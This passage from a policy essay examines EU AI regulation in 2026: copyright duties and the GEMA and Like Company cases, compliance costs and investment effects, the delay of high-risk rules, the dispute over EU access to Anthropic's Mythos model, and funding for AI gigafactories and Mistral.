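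Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and not to crawl websites that authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to give rightholders a contact point for complaints.

In the Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, developers list the main public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private data, used their customers' data, or used synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, most developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

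A newspaper can therefore often find out whether a developer used its website, but the summary does not list individual works, so a novelist cannot check whether a particular book was in the training data. The compromise between transparency and trade secrets is reasonable for large websites but gives little help to individual authors, who are least able to investigate for themselves.

The AI Office enforces both duties and has asked more than 30 companies about them, but according to the Act's recitals it should not check training data work by work. An author who wants compensation still has to sue in a national court under copyright law.

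### Models trained outside the EU

Most frontier developers train their models in the United States, where they may be able to rely on "fair use", an exception that is broader and more flexible than those in EU law. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. A developer that copies a French novel onto a server in Oregon can argue that French copyright law does not apply to that copy.

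Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the Act's copyright duty, wherever the training took place. The aim is to prevent developers from gaining an advantage by training in a country with weaker copyright protection. On this view, the EU is setting a condition for selling the model in Europe rather than regulating copying done abroad, much as it requires imported toys to meet European safety rules.

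The duty to publish a training-data summary clearly applies to models trained abroad, because it arises when the model enters the EU market. The duty to have a copyright policy is more open to challenge. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that its policy complies because that law did not apply to the copying in Oregon, whatever the recital says. But the article expressly requires developers to identify and respect reservations of rights, and most developers train abroad, so this reading would remove much of the duty's effect.

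If the Commission is right, it can fine the developer, but the AI Act still gives a French novelist no claim for damages over copying in Oregon. The territorial argument is also much weaker once the model or its answers reach users in Europe, and both leading cases concern that situation.

### GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics inside a model

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". When users asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, it reproduced them mostly correctly without searching the web. The court had to decide whether the models contained copies of the lyrics, and whether the text and data mining exception allowed this.

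On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, because it considered them too long and complex for the models' output to match them by coincidence. It also found that a text can be copied in a model's parameters even if it exists there only as a set of probabilities.

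The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made in preparing training data, but not memorised lyrics, because retaining an entire work goes beyond extracting information from it. The court also found that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright and that OpenAI was responsible for them, not the users, who had typed only simple requests. It rejected a claim that garbled lyrics had violated the songwriters' personal rights. The judgment was not final when issued.

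The judgment makes memorisation itself a legal risk for developers, even if a filter stops users from seeing the text. They can reduce this risk by removing duplicates from the training data, since models tend to memorise text that appears many times. Tests for memorised text are also useful under data protection law, because a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics may also be able to reproduce somebody's address.

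Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that downloads an open-weight model onto a server in Germany may be copying every work the model has memorised. A company that uses a model through an API holds no copy of it, but could still be responsible for lyrics in its own chatbot's answers. Some developers promise to cover their customers' copyright losses, but the promise may not cover the customer's own product.

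Other courts may disagree with the Munich judgment. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model which stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an "infringing copy". Within the EU, only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Verfassungsblog (2025) considered it reasonable to argue that a model can be a copy, but expected that the Court could avoid the question in its first case on generative AI.

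### Like Company v Google: news in a chatbot's answers

That first case concerned a July 2023 article in which a Hungarian website about Lake Balaton reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. According to Luis Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), the answer mentioned a 25-by-15-metre pool and local critics, neither of which was in the article.

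The website's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest. The company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. It says Google infringed this right by using the articles to train its models and by reusing them in answers. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, it also argues that the answers replace visits to its website, which depends on advertising revenue.

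The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, who advises the Court's judges, proposed answers on 3 November. His opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating.

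*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the question about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had likewise called the link between that question and the facts "spurious at best". Szpunar nevertheless takes the view that the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional, so this part of the opinion is encouraging for developers but not settled.

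**On answers,** Szpunar is less favourable to Google. Gemini can look up web pages while it prepares an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights in two situations:

- the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall
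- the answer reuses the article's wording or presentation so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original

Anyone may use facts, so a chatbot may report that Kozsó wants dolphins, but it may not retell the whole article in much the same way. Changing the words does not necessarily avoid infringement. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to such use when they make articles freely available.

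Like Company could still lose. Its only example does not seem to meet Szpunar's test, because so much of the answer was invented. It is slightly awkward that a chatbot that makes things up is less likely to infringe the publisher's right than one that summarises faithfully. This happens because the right protects the publisher's work, not the accuracy of what others say about it.

The opinion matters at least as much to companies that build on models as to the developers. Suppose a travel agency in Porto adds a news assistant to its website, using a lawfully trained model. If the agency's software fetches newspaper articles and the assistant retells them, the agency, rather than the developer, may be infringing the publishers' rights. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if such use is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and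 effective measures against it. The agency would do well to respect paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, keep its summaries short and link to the originals.

### Should developers have to pay for what they train on?

Supporters of stricter licensing argue that developers profit from other people's work and then compete with them. An opt-out puts the burden on millions of authors and publishers, many of whom do not know how to use it or cannot bear the consequences of using it. Thibault Schrepel, in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies, although no competition authority has found that they can. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. His objection is strong in the case of a small publisher that depends on Google for its readers.

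Supporters of wider exceptions reply that training mostly extracts facts and patterns, which copyright has never protected. They add that without such exceptions, a developer would have to find and pay the owners of billions of texts, most of which contribute almost nothing to the finished model, and only the richest companies could do so. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of copyright scholars urges the Court to be cautious because the facts of Like Company are unclear. They warn that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. They also doubt that such an economy would solve the problem of consent or ensure that creators get a fair share of the money.

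If a publisher licenses its archive to an AI company, the journalists who wrote the articles may receive very little of the fee. A law that required licences would need rules on how to share the proceeds. Royalty societies such as GEMA already share out proceeds for music.

The case for payment is strongest where a chatbot's answer replaces the original, because the loss is easiest to show and one can tell whose work the chatbot used. It is weaker for training itself, where any one work contributes very little. Szpunar's approach follows this distinction fairly closely, but letting developers train without paying is fair to authors only if they can opt out without disappearing from search results. Copyright law does not guarantee that, so publishers may depend on the Commission's competition case against Google to make their opt-out usable.

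## Do the rules hold back European AI companies?

European founders, investors and politicians often blame EU rules for the fact that the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. The charge combines four claims:

- the cost of compliance weighs most on small companies
- unclear rules deter investors
- new AI products reach Europe late
- duties that cost every company about the same protect large companies from small competitors

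The evidence supports the claim about small companies' costs, at least for high-risk applications. It also supports the claim about late products, although data protection and competition law contributed more to the delays than the AI Act did. The evidence on investment is mixed, and there is little evidence on whether the rules protect large companies. None of it shows that regulation is the main reason Europe is behind.

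### What compliance costs

A 2021 study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated the costs of the proposed Act. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the headline estimate that compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then warned that a small company with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) replied that this was too high. It had estimated that a new quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own work) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, so the critics seem to have quoted the worst case. A company pays the full amount only if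 it makes a high-risk system and does not yet have a quality management system.

Commission staff left this item out of their estimate because they thought most makers of AI systems already had such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That assumption fits a maker of medical devices better than a young software company. If the Lyon company that makes the recruitment tool has annual revenue of €2 million, setting up the system would cost 10% to 17% of that. For a competitor with revenue of €200 million, the same sum is less than 0.2%. The competitor would probably need a more elaborate system, but not one costing a hundred times as much.

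The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build a general-purpose model. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours regulating AI, assumed that five people on San Francisco salaries would work on compliance for three months, and that the model would fail its first external evaluation and need a second. These assumptions are cautious, but the estimate is based on the European Parliament's draft. The final Act's duties continue after release, so the true cost could be higher. Even a cost several times higher would be a small part of a frontier developer's budget.

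All these figures are forecasts made before the text was final. Nobody can measure what the high-risk rules cost until companies have to follow them, and the technical standards that will determine much of the compliance work are still unfinished.

### Relief for smaller companies

The AI Omnibus extended several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", slightly larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists simpler technical documents, a quality management system proportionate to the company's size, and lower maximum fines. The quality management concession addresses the largest item in CEPS's estimate.

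The maximum fine for smaller companies is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, while for large companies it is the higher of the two. A company with a turnover of €20 million that breaks the high-risk rules therefore faces a maximum fine of €600,000 (3% of turnover) instead of €15 million. Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, does not include this lower cap, so a small European model developer gets less protection than a small application maker.

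Small companies and small mid-caps will also have priority in a regulatory sandbox that the AI Office may set up. A sandbox lets companies test products under an authority's supervision before selling them. But the Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open their national sandboxes, a year later than planned, so some start-ups will have to wait longer. The Omnibus also lets the bodies that assess products use single applications and unified procedures across the AI Act and product safety law, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

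The Commission expected simpler documentation to save smaller companies at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, welcomed the Omnibus and cited projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's estimates simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings. For instance, an estimate of companies' paperwork costs leaves out the harm to applicants rejected by a badly tested tool. The relief also lowers only the cost of documentation, so the Lyon company still has to test whether its tool disadvantages women.

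### Do unclear rules deter investors?

The best evidence comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses data on venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This "triple-difference" design controls for changes that affected all European start-ups, or data companies everywhere. In Europe's data-dependent industries, financing rounds with US investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

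An earlier draft, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), compared the EU with the US more simply. Deals led by American investors fell by about 21%, and deals by EU investors fell by a statistically insignificant 13%. Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely. The GDPR therefore seems to have made American investors more dependent on local partners, who may have found it easier to judge whether a start-up complied.

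*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2021 study by three of the same economists, had already found a relative fall in European deals, especially for new and data-related companies. In a press release, the Data Catalyst Institute put the fall at 26.1% in the number of deals a month and 33.8% in the money per deal. The institute supported two of the economists and campaigned on data policy, which is a reason to prefer the newer study. The newer study also has a stronger design.

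Research on mobile apps found an even larger effect, but its evidence is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The study lacks a comparison group because the GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever its developer is based.

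Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed to another cause: Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 disappeared in a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about 3% of its apps between the second and third quarters of that year. This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the whole decline, but one in seven of the 650 German app developers whom Janßen and colleagues surveyed had withdrawn an app because of the law's new requirements and costs.

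These findings may not carry over to the AI Act. The GDPR took effect for almost every online business on a single day and reduced what many could earn from advertising. Most AI applications face few or no duties under the AI Act, and its rules take effect in stages. But American investors may have held back because it is hard to judge from a distance whether a start-up complies with vague rules, and distant investors in high-risk AI start-ups could face the same problem.

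Those rules have been hard to predict. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. It published draft guidelines in May and held a consultation on them until 23 June, less than six weeks before the rules were originally due to apply on 2 August. The law that postponed the rules appeared in the Official Journal only on 24 July. A start-up planning its budget that spring could not know whether it would have to comply in the summer or more than a year later.

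It is less clear whether this drove investors away. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that venture investment in AI in the 27 member states has not risen above its 2021 level. But 2021 was both a boom year for venture capital worldwide and the year the Commission proposed the Act. AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised €1.03 billion in 2026, which FoxxeLabs' *European AI Funding Surge* calls the largest seed round in European history. A famous founder can raise money when an unknown one could not, so this example does not settle the question either.

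Erixon (2026) says in *Europe's AI overregulation* that 74 AI companies had left Europe because of the Act by March 2026, and that an acquaintance in the German technology sector later counted 136. Both counts depend on a judgement about why each company moved. European start-ups were also leaving long before the Act. Of the 147 founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

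Defenders of regulation also have a weak statistic. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) found that AI patent applications grew by 98% in the EU and by 79% in the US around the time of the AI Act. But the paper's "after" period is only 2021, when the Act was still a proposal and companies did not yet have to comply with it.

### Which products came late?

The table lists the best-known cases of AI products that companies delayed or withheld in the EU, or that an authority blocked.

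| Product | Delayed, withheld or blocked | Law at issue | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in Italy | March 2023 | GDPR | Returned in April 2023 |
| Google's chatbot Bard | May 2023 | GDPR | Launched in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024 | GDPR | A limited version arrived in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived in spring 2025 |
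| Meta's Llama models that process images | July 2024 | GDPR | The licence of April 2025 still excluded EU companies |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | June 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Apple gave no launch date |

Products do reach Europe late, usually by one to nine months, but so far the AI Act has had little to do with the best-documented delays. It was not the main law at issue in any of them, and its duties for model developers had not begun when the first five occurred. Stricter enforcement could change this, for example if a developer needs longer to finish its risk assessment.

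Apple and the Commission blame each other for the latest delay to an EU rollout. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rival assistants the same access to its devices as Siri. Apple says the Commission rejected its proposal for a gradual solution over 18 months that would have protected users' data. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He added that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". That is true, but the law does prevent Apple from keeping the advantages of a new product to itself, which made an early launch less attractive.

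Companies have an interest in blaming laws they dislike, and they also delay launches for other reasons. *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Siri AI is also delayed in China, where Apple cites different regulations and infrastructure. In the EU, the delay covers only the iPhone and iPad, whose operating systems the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act, so Apple's explanation is at least plausible.

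Late products hurt European consumers more clearly than they hurt European AI companies. A small company that makes its own assistant may even benefit from a few months without Siri AI. The Llama case is different, because a European start-up could not build on those models while its American competitors could. It could still use other open-weight models, but had fewer to choose from.

### Do the duties protect the largest companies?

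Fixed costs favor companies that can spread them over the most sales. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the Act is likely to raise barriers to entry, which would protect the profits of companies that succeed in the EU and could reduce innovation over time.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study published by the IMF, found some support for this in share prices. It examines how investors reacted when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Companies with a deep presence in the EU that were also quickly hiring AI staff gained more than others, especially if they had experience of complying with rules. Company size did not explain the result. Investors therefore seem to have expected companies that knew EU regulation, including some European ones, to have an advantage. But share prices reflect expectations, and most start-ups have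 no listed shares, so the study cannot show how the Act affects new competitors.

Evidence from the GDPR is also inconclusive. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies that found websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, but only for a while.

Defenders of the AI Act argue that its duties for large developers protect the smaller companies that build on their models. If the Californian developer tests its model for dangerous abilities and documents its limits, the Lyon company does not have to do this work, which it could not do as well. Without these duties, small companies would have to negotiate for the information or bear the risk themselves. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the organisations behind the open letter calling for full enforcement against frontier developers said such enforcement would benefit European companies.

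This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, because the Act reserves its most expensive duties for the most capable ones. But the benefit depends on what developers disclose, and the legal minimum does not include test results. The argument also does not apply to the Lyon company's own duties. The high-risk rules are the part of the Act most likely to protect incumbents, because a large software company can spread the fixed costs of complying over many products.

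### Capital, energy and the divided single market

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote his report at the Commission's request. People who claim that regulation holds Europe back usually start with it. Draghi does criticise the burden of EU rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act, but he also blames scarce risk capital, high energy prices and a single market still divided along national lines. He found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a serious disadvantage when training a model can take thousands of chips running for months.

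Even with no compliance costs, a European AI developer would still have struggled to compete with American ones, because the gap in capital is so large. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the US, according to figures that Jia and colleagues cite. Since 2013, there have been 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion in the US and 11 in the EU. HumanXAI (2026), using data from the research company Crunchbase, reports that all European start-ups together raised $58 billion in 2025. In February 2026 alone, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion.

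Computing power depends on money and energy. A company can plan a data centre in months, but HumanXAI notes that permits for power and land can take years. Some of those permits are also a regulatory burden, but changing the AI Act could not remove it.

Tomić and Dragičević tried to measure how much each factor contributes to the gap between the EU and the US in research spending as a share of GDP. Their analysis covers 33 countries from 2005 to 2023:

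| Factor | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| A less integrated market | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7%, not statistically significant |

The shares overlap and add up to more than 100%. The last row uses an OECD index of how far regulation restricts competition in markets for goods and services, which is a poor measure of data protection or AI law. All the years in the analysis also predate the adoption of the AI Act. The analysis supports the view that capital and industrial structure matter a great deal, but it cannot show that digital rules matter little.

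Regulation and market fragmentation also partly overlap as explanations, because differing national laws help to fragment the market. A start-up that expands from Estonia to Spain, for example, meets different company, tax, employment and insolvency laws. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2026) lists fragmented services, limited finance, rigid labour markets and regulation together as limits on what Europe can gain from AI. The AI Act may reduce fragmentation, because without it companies could have faced 27 national AI laws.

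The order of events is the best reason to doubt that the AI Act caused the gap. OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than two years before the Act's first bans applied, and by then American companies already had most of the capital, chips and experienced researchers. Britain, where the Act does not apply, has not produced an independent rival to OpenAI either.

### The campaign to pause the Act

Before the Act was final, more than 150 executives from companies such as Renault, Heineken, Airbus and Siemens signed a letter warning of its costs, according to 150sec. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

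The Commission refused within days. Dozens of civil-society organisations wrote to oppose any delay, arguing that it would weaken people's rights and create more uncertainty for companies. The duties for model developers began on schedule that August, and Mistral AI signed the Code of Practice. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus delayed them.

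The executives got most of what they wanted for applications and nothing for new models. That outcome fits the evidence fairly well. Small companies would have found the high-risk rules the hardest to afford, and the standards they needed did not exist. The duties for models fall mostly on companies that can easily pay for them, and the Code already explained how to comply.

ALFIE notes that civil-society groups criticised the Omnibus as a retreat from rights they had fought for. They have a point about the length of the delay, but their argument that a pause creates uncertainty is weaker once the new dates are law. A further postponement would strengthen that argument again. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research institute, argues that applying the Act could make Europe less dependent on American technology if the EU also reforms its capital markets. The delay gives the Lyon company more time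 to prepare but does not help it raise money.

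## Can the EU build its own AI while constraining foreign developers?

The EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe, but it cannot make a foreign developer sell there. A 2026 dispute over an American model, Claude Mythos, showed how much this limit matters. The EU is also trying to build its own AI capacity, but most of it does not exist yet, and it will depend on American chips.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

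Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 as a model that could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had similar tools. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first organisations were mainly American, including government agencies, companies and several banks. The British AI Security Institute could also test the model, but no EU authority could.

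Europeans still benefited indirectly, because when an American company fixes its software, its European customers get the fix too. The exclusion mattered more for software used mainly in Europe, such as a national tax system, and for officials who had to judge how dangerous the model was.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen of the Commission that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for such tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

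OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access that month to its new model for finding security flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. The offer was also good marketing, since OpenAI's main competitor had not given the EU access. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. The agency had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

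Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic decided at the start of June to let ENISA join Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. They were also discussing how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. This mattered because an agency that uses such a model to search its own networks may reveal their weaknesses to the company that runs it.

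Before they had finished, the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic worked to address the department's concerns. There is no public sign that the EU's protest played a part.

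US control over access was therefore a main subject when a parliamentary committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, said the American decision showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Anthropic's Donny Greenberg replied that the company was working with the US government on a framework to make access more predictable. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

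On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after it agreed in principle to give access (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

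### Why the AI Act could not secure access

The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which the Act does not require any developer to do. Releasing a model only to a few European companies would probably count as placing it on the market, since the definition does not require that everyone can buy it. But the developer can choose those companies and exclude public authorities.

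In May a Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers let the Commission examine a model to check whether it complies with the Act or poses systemic risks. They do not entitle ENISA or a hospital to keep using the model to search their own networks for flaws, and that use is the main attraction of Glasswing.

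ENISA got the model by agreement, and the Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission, although The Next Web describes ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The approaching deadline may have made Anthropic more willing to agree. But OpenAI offered access in the same period without a public dispute, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

An EU requirement to supply Mythos would not have helped in June either. Faced with conflicting orders from Washington and Brussels, an American company would almost certainly have obeyed Washington. The EU's strongest sanction is to remove a model from the market, which is useless when Europeans already cannot get the model. The sanction also does more harm to Europe as Europe grows more dependent. If thousands of European companies have built products on Claude, a ban would hurt them as well as Anthropic.

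For now the Commission is relying on agreements. Sioli told the July hearing that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users. The blueprint could prevent another five-month negotiation, but it could not prevent another American order.

Some officials thought Mythos was getting too much attention. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already fixing flaws with less capable models. Despina Spanou of the Commission urged governments not to neglect basic protections. According to LaCasse, six of the 27 member states had not yet passed a national law under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which they could do without Anthropic's involvement.

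### Paying for computing power

The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The EU's main response in AI is to fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in which the EU and participating countries pool money.

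That body has put 12 supercomputers into operation, including JUPITER in Germany. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). These are useful for research and smaller models. The Commission wants up to seven much larger sites, called gigafactories, for training frontier models. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, enough to more than double the EU's AI computing power.

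The Commission presents this as a €30 billion effort, but little of the money is certain.

| Source of money | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU budget | €1 billion | Committed |
| EU budget after 2027 | €4 billion | Depends on a budget the EU has not adopted |
| Member states | About €5 billion | Must at least match the EU's share; some are still completing budget procedures |
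| Private investors | €20 billion | Expected |

The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, but it will not pay for construction. It therefore cannot have spent any of the committed €1 billion on computing time yet. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. At that rate, €1 billion supports infrastructure worth about €5.9 billion. The Commission estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the committed money is enough for little more than one site.

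No AI gigafactory is running yet. Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development* describes the original plan for up to five sites, with a call for bids in early 2026. The call came on 30 July. In November the organisers extended the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites should start operating within 18 months of selection, so even if the organisers choose the winners by spring 2027, the last site may not open until autumn 2028.

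The sites could still make a difference. If 100,000 chips ran at the speed of the H100 chips in the Commission's example, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and people who know how to train a frontier model. The whole €30 billion (about $34 billion) is less than a third of what OpenAI raised in February 2026.

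### Who will use the new computers?

European AI companies may not be able to use all of the gigafactories' capacity at first. The tender therefore allows large American cloud companies to become "anchor customers", whose long contracts would reassure investors. The services these companies sell from the sites may not have to meet the sites' sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

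Without large customers, the buildings could be half-empty. A bidder that relies on a few of them must present a plan, with deadlines, for bringing in more European customers. This is a reasonable compromise if the authorities enforce the plan, but that will be difficult if a site cannot survive without its American customers.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to speed up the building of data centres. When the Commission announced it in 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. In its impact assessment, the Commission found that data centre developers often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts let them recover their investment sooner. Faster permits could therefore produce more data centres in Europe without making Europe much more independent.

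Policies to spread the use of AI can also increase dependence on foreign developers. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 promised about €1 billion, largely from existing programmes, to help industries and public services adopt AI. In June 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe became the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, and by November he was preparing a blueprint for an industrial strategy, as Uuk notes. A factory that builds its processes on Claude may become more productive, but it also becomes more vulnerable to a US government order.

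Public purchasing could have the opposite effect. Governments buy a lot of software, and a large contract can help a young company more than a grant because it also brings experience and a reputation. Governments can reserve contracts for European suppliers or set conditions that favour them. In October 2025 the Commission took the second approach in a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions, judging bidders partly on their exposure to foreign laws.

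After the events of June, that approach is easier to defend than a simple preference for European companies. A city has good reason to ask whether a foreign government could switch off its software overnight. If it asks only where the supplier has its headquarters, it may pay more for a worse product that still runs on an American cloud.

### Mistral as a test case

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the closest thing the EU has to a frontier developer. In 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. This was the largest private share sale by any European technology company, but Anthropic's February round was about nine times as large. Samsung led Mistral's round with two other investors, one of them the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission helped set up. American venture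 funds and the chipmaker Nvidia also took part.

Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC. Its main selling point is the control it gives customers. It publishes the parameters of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own computers, where neither Mistral nor any government can switch them off remotely. This argument for its products received a lot of publicity in June.

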